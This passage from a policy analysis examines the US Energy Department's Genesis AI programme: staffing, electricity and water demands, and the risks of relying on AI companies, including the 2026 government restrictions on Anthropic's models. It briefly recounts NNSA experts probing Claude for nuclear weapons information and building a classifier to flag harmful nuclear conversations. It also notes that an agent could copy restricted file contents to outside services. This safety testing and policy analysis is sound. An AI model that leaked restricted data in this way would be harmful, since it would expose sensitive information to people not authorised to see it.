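The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, well below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Laboratory contractors do not have to follow that scale, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. IFP says companies often have more talent as well as more computing power. It also says the department needs strong programme managers and full-time staff who understand the many kinds of partnership agreement. DOE has been building teams for Genesis, but thousands of its civil servants accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid resignation in 2025. Most did not work on AI, but a programme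 with thousands of applicants also needs experienced administrators.

The clearest documented staff loss at the laboratories is at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, which laid off 114 people in May 2025, according to *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* (Dabbs and Marshall, 2025). DOE has since renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the Genesis challenge on the power grid builds on its modelling. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico warned at the time that Trump's proposed cuts could eliminate more than 7,700 jobs across the laboratories. Congress rejected most of those cuts, so his forecast is poor evidence of how many people have left.

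DOE's main reply is to train more people. In October 2026 it announced a graduate fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, who will spend time at both a national laboratory and a company. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) puts the cost at up to $100 million, with $20 million in the 2027 fiscal year and the rest dependent on Congress. The degrees take four years, so if the first fellows start in autumn 2027, they will finish in 2031, after Gil's target date for doubling the laboratories' productivity.

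The fellowship also covers only a thousandth of the 100,000 scientists and engineers whom Gil wants to train within ten years. For the rest, DOE is developing shorter courses with universities, and Axios names Purdue as an early adopter. Training working researchers may help sooner. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools but only 27% thought they had enough training in them. A physicist who knows her instrument and learns to use AI well could be more useful to Genesis than a machine-learning expert with no accelerator experience.

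### Electricity and water

At the House hearing in December 2025, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told Gil, "My energy bill has gone up because of data centers." According to MeriTalk, he said that households in his state were paying for the infrastructure that data centres need. This can happen when a utility builds lines and power stations for a few very large customers and recovers the cost from everyone. But if a utility has spare capacity, a new customer can instead help pay for existing infrastructure.

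Subramanyam's complaint is about commercial data centres, and Virginia has more of them than any other state. DOE's own machines are a small part of the problem. If its main supercomputers ran at 100 megawatts all year, they would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours, or about 0.02% of US electricity.

DOE also promotes the growth of commercial data centres. In April 2025 Wright proposed data centres on as many as 16 federal sites, including several national laboratories, with the first operating by the end of 2027. Dabbs and Marshall reported that he expected large technology companies to use most of the computing power and the laboratories some of it. DOE chose four sites that July: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A single large commercial campus could use more power than all of DOE's supercomputers, so critics have a much stronger case against this policy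 than against Genesis's own computing.

The University of Michigan wants to build a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos, the NNSA laboratory in New Mexico. Its regents voted seven to one in November 2026 to approve $785 million for construction, despite opposition over noise, emissions and the nearby Huron River (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*). The centre would open in 2031 with 50 megawatts of power and might grow to 100.

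A 100-megawatt facility running at full power all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. That would supply about 73,000 homes, based on the ratio that the project's leader, Steven Ceccio, gave to Planet Detroit. The facility's power demand would be about 0.6% of Michigan's peak of 18 gigawatts (WKAR (2026)), and the facility would be a fourteenth of the size of the commercial data centre planned for nearby Saline Township. The university told Representative Debbie Dingell that it and Los Alamos had worked closely with the local electricity company from the start (University of Michigan (2026)).

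The water estimate has gone up. In The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, Ceccio expected a maximum of 500,000 gallons a day and said the local utility had 8 to 10 million to spare. Giella (2026) reports in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that the university's figure was 650,000 by November, which is still only 6.5% to 8% of the spare supply. The university is considering treated wastewater and other ways to cool the building, but cooling by evaporation uses more water and usually less electricity.

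On these numbers the centre would not exhaust the area's power or water. Residents have a stronger complaint about who decides, because the university is exempt from local zoning rules and property tax. The township board formally opposed the project in March, and in April the water utility voted not to commit water or sewer services to data centres for 12 months, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. Unless the utility extends it, that moratorium will expire before construction is due to begin in late 2027. Some people also oppose the project because Los Alamos has confirmed that it would use the centre for nuclear weapons research.

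The university and Los Alamos signed their first agreement before Genesis existed, so the programme cannot account for the whole dispute. Los Alamos has committed no money, and a spokesperson told Giella that the classified part of the centre was not in NNSA's budget plans for future years.

Gil wants to meet the demand for electricity by building more supply. He told the December hearing that DOE was working towards a "renaissance" in nuclear and fusion energy, with a national plan to deliver fusion power plants in the early 2030s. Three months later he spoke of commercially viable plants in the 2030s. No fusion plant has yet supplied a grid, and even the early 2030s would be years after Wright wants data centres running on DOE land. New fission reactors could come sooner, but few are likely to be ready by the end of 2027. In the meantime, household electricity bills will depend largely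 on whether state regulators make data centres pay for the power lines and power stations they need.

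## Whether reliance on AI companies is safe

Company contributions could ease DOE's shortage of computing power, but they expose it to several dangers that critics often treat as one. DOE could lose access to a model that its scientists depend on. Sensitive data could leak through a company's model. Suppliers could gain too much say over what DOE researches and buys. A remedy for one danger can worsen another or leave it unchanged. If a laboratory signs up three suppliers instead of one, it can replace any of them more easily, but two more companies may handle its data. If it runs a company's model on its own computers, it protects its data better but may depend on that company just as much.

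### Losing access to a model

The best test so far involves Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because the government restricted its products twice in 2026.

DOE first worked with Anthropic on safety. NNSA experts know how nuclear weapons work, so they can judge whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build one. In April 2024 they began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

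The partners then built a classifier, a program that flags nuclear-related conversations that are likely to cause harm. It was 96% accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, regards the safeguard as security theatre. She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument is convincing about secrets but less convincing about published physics and engineering, which a capable model might explain and combine for someone who could not do so alone. Outsiders cannot tell how much Claude would help such a person without seeing NNSA's results.

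Meanwhile, the laboratories became customers of AI companies. In July 2025, Livermore made Claude available to its whole staff of about 10,000, for research that includes nuclear deterrence and materials science, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. EnergyNow (2025) reported that in December Anthropic offered DOE a dedicated engineering team to build AI agents and specialised Claude "skills" for the laboratories. Scientists would need much longer to rebuild and retest a set of agents than to switch chatbots, which they can do in an afternoon.

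The first restriction came from a dispute that did not involve DOE. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government typically puts on foreign adversaries. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months. FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* later described a six-month phase-out for other agencies that already used Claude, so the deadline was unclear.

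DOE responded cautiously. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. On 3 March, Berkeley posted a short notice directing staff to its latest guidance. Hegseth had also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, which was awkward for any laboratory working for the Pentagon. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found that federally funded laboratories did not know, for example, whether an engineer at a laboratory with Pentagon work could still use Claude to debug code for an unrelated project. Some research organisations were freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and trying out other models.

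On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco gave DOE time by pausing Trump's order, and the government's central purchasing agency, GSA, made Anthropic's products available again. An appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's own exclusion in place. By July, Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories were piloting Claude for coding. DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told FedScoop, "We'll just wait to see how that plays out," and said DOE had some time to keep working with Claude because it had bought it in 2024.

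The second restriction came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. The models had been on the market for three days. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House gave the company about 90 minutes to comply, and it had to turn both models off. Fable 5 returned for everyone at the start of July, but Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved US organisations, as Newsday reported. A laboratory that still used an older Claude model could have carried on. But even a ban that applied only to foreign nationals would hurt the laboratories more than most employers, because many of their scientists are not US citizens.

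The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic. In August Lin struck down one and blocked the government-wide ban. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat a contractor's honest, open restrictions as a supply chain risk.

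DOE can keep using Claude because Lin's ruling still stands. But *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) notes that the surviving designation rests on a law that covers federal purchasing broadly, so another agency might try to use the same power. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case.

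Two weeks after the September ruling, the White House named Anthropic among the companies contributing to Genesis. DOE was therefore accepting help with its main AI programme from a company that the Pentagon still called a national security risk.

In both cases the government, not the company, cut off the model. DOE had no part in either dispute and could not have prevented them with a better contract. Suppliers' own rules still matter. The February order stemmed from limits that Anthropic placed on its product, and a weapons laboratory could run into similar limits. But the Anthropic case gives little reason to fear that a company will simply walk away from DOE. The known harm so far is months of uncertainty and a few weeks without two new models. It would have been greater if Lin had ruled the other way, or if the laboratories had already built their experiments around Claude.

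DOE decided it needed more suppliers. Joulix, its suite of AI tools for employees, already offered Google's Gemini alongside Claude, and by July DOE was adding OpenAI's models. Zimmer did not plan to add xAI's Grok because few employees had asked for it.

Having more suppliers would protect DOE from a ban on one company, but not from a rule that applies to all of them. Suppose DOE has three suppliers and a 10% chance of losing each one in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the government restricts every leading model at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about 5%. The June order was closer to a restriction on all leading models, because it targeted particular models for what they could do.

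Open-weight models protect against both. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so DOE could download a copy and run it for as long as it liked. Scientists could also rerun an old analysis on exactly the same model, which they cannot do with a company's own model once the company retires it. However, open-weight models tend to be weaker than the companies' best, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so DOE might not want to use them for sensitive work. DOE would also need its own chips and staff to run them. They make more sense as a backup than as a replacement, and only if the laboratories test their important tools with these models before they need the backup.

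### Leaking sensitive data

The laboratories' data includes classified weapons information and unclassified material restricted by law, such as export-controlled designs, companies' trade secrets and personal records. Language models can memorise some of their training data, and researchers have got them to repeat passages word for word. Companies host many of the models the laboratories use. Critics conclude that restricted data could reach people not authorised to see it.

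The risk of leaking restricted information depends on where the model runs and what data it was trained on. If a scientist pastes a restricted reactor design into a chatbot on a company's servers, the design has left the laboratory even if the company never trains on it. If the laboratory trains its own model on the design, the design stays inside, but anyone who later gets access to the model might be able to extract parts of it.

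The laboratories use company models both on classified networks and as commercial products. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the laboratory has since moved to a classified network. Scientists there can ask about classified work without sending their questions to OpenAI's servers. Livermore's laboratory-wide version of Claude is a commercial product, and its safety depends much more on what employees type into it.

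DOE's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells staff not to enter data that is more restricted than a tool's approval allows. The rule applies to prompts taken together as well as one at a time, because harmless facts can reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, an engineer might ask about an alloy, a temperature and a delivery date on different days, and the three questions together might reveal what she is building. If a model produces controlled information, staff must follow DOE's existing procedures for data spills.

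But the policy does not apply to basic or applied research, which is most of what Genesis funds, or to AI that forms part of a national security system. DOE's stated reason is that it does not want to restrict experimental work. Researchers must still follow DOE's older security rules, so they are not free to enter secret information into a chatbot. However, those rules were not written for AI, and the AI policy does not cover DOE's most ambitious AI users.

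At the House hearing in December 2025, Gil gave a fuller answer about the models that Genesis itself would build. MeriTalk reported that he said DOE would restrict access to each model according to its training data, because "we know that models represent data." DOE might share an open model trained only on public science, but it would not export a model containing classified information to a private company. It would also train separate models for separate fields, so that sensitive information from one field would be less likely to turn up in another field's model.

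Gil's rule is a good answer to the worry about memorised training data. If DOE gives a model the same protection as the most sensitive file it was trained on, anyone who extracts that file was usually already allowed to see it. The rule works less well when people have permission to see different parts of the data. Suppose two rival fusion companies each give DOE measurements from their machines. A model trained on both sets might predict plasma behaviour better than a model trained on either alone, but under the rule neither company could use it unless the other agreed. DOE could train a separate model for each company, but would then lose the benefit of combining their data.

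The same problem affects the whole platform. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) web page, which DOE has since updated, describes Genesis as bringing together its computing, data and AI in "a single integrated system". DOE can connect its computers without giving every model access to all the data, but the more strictly it separates the data, the less its models can learn from the combined data.

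Gil's rule also does not cover secrets that people or agents put in prompts after a model is trained. A rule about training data would not stop an agent with permission to read a restricted folder from copying part of a file into a request to an outside service. DOE would need to limit which files each agent can open, which services it can contact and how long the companies keep its requests. DOE's inspector general could audit those limits by sampling what the agents sent.

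### Influence over DOE's choices

The companies' contributions to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE set up in February 2026 to work with outside partners, raise a different worry. According to Wilkinson, 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Google announced $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text that companies usually charge for when customers use a model.

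The announced value of such a gift can exceed both what it costs the company and what it is worth to DOE. Suppose a company pledges $200 million of AI services at its normal prices, and it costs the company $3 to supply what it sells for $10. The company can announce a $200 million gift but will spend at most $60 million on it, and less if scientists leave some of the credits unused. If DOE would have bought only $80 million of the same services with its own money, the gift is worth about $80 million to DOE.

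Companies also hope to earn money later. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, a senior vice president at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, as saying companies would invest first "and then the revenue will flow". He found the arrangement encouraging and thought it was more about building something together than about money. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that AI companies had already sold their services cheaply to federal agencies in 2025 in the hope of wide use.

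A free trial isn't improper, and it gives DOE useful computing. But a laboratory that spends two years building tools around free credits will eventually have to pay full price or rebuild them. It can protect itself by agreeing on future prices at the start and by keeping its own copies of its data, code and any models it has trained.

Contributions could also affect which research DOE supports. The department required large teams in its $293 million competition to include a private-sector partner and encouraged small teams to do the same. Wilkinson reported that companies lead few of the projects from that round, but that more companies took part than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations. The requirement makes sense for a project on building nuclear plants, but it is harder to justify for basic physics research that no company expects to profit from. Scientists proposing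 such research may have had to apply as a small team.

NNSA's testing also creates a possible conflict of interest, because DOE accepts tools from the same companies whose models its experts may examine for nuclear dangers. There is no evidence that these contributions have made any test less strict, but the results are secret, so outsiders could not easily tell if they had. DOE could reduce the risk by keeping the officials who negotiate contributions out of decisions about testing.

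At the December hearing, Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and April McClain Delaney of Maryland, both Democrats, urged Gil not to limit the partnerships to a select group of companies, and he agreed. DOE can now point out that the consortium has grown to about 70 members and so includes more than the largest companies.

The contributions are much more concentrated than the membership. Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI account for 71% of the $2.4 billion, and Nvidia alone for 42%. Nvidia also supplies chips for several of the supercomputers that DOE is building. Some of this concentration is hard to avoid, since very few companies make advanced AI chips. But regardless of how many members the consortium has, the representatives' concern will be justified if most Genesis projects run on one company's chips and one or two companies' models.
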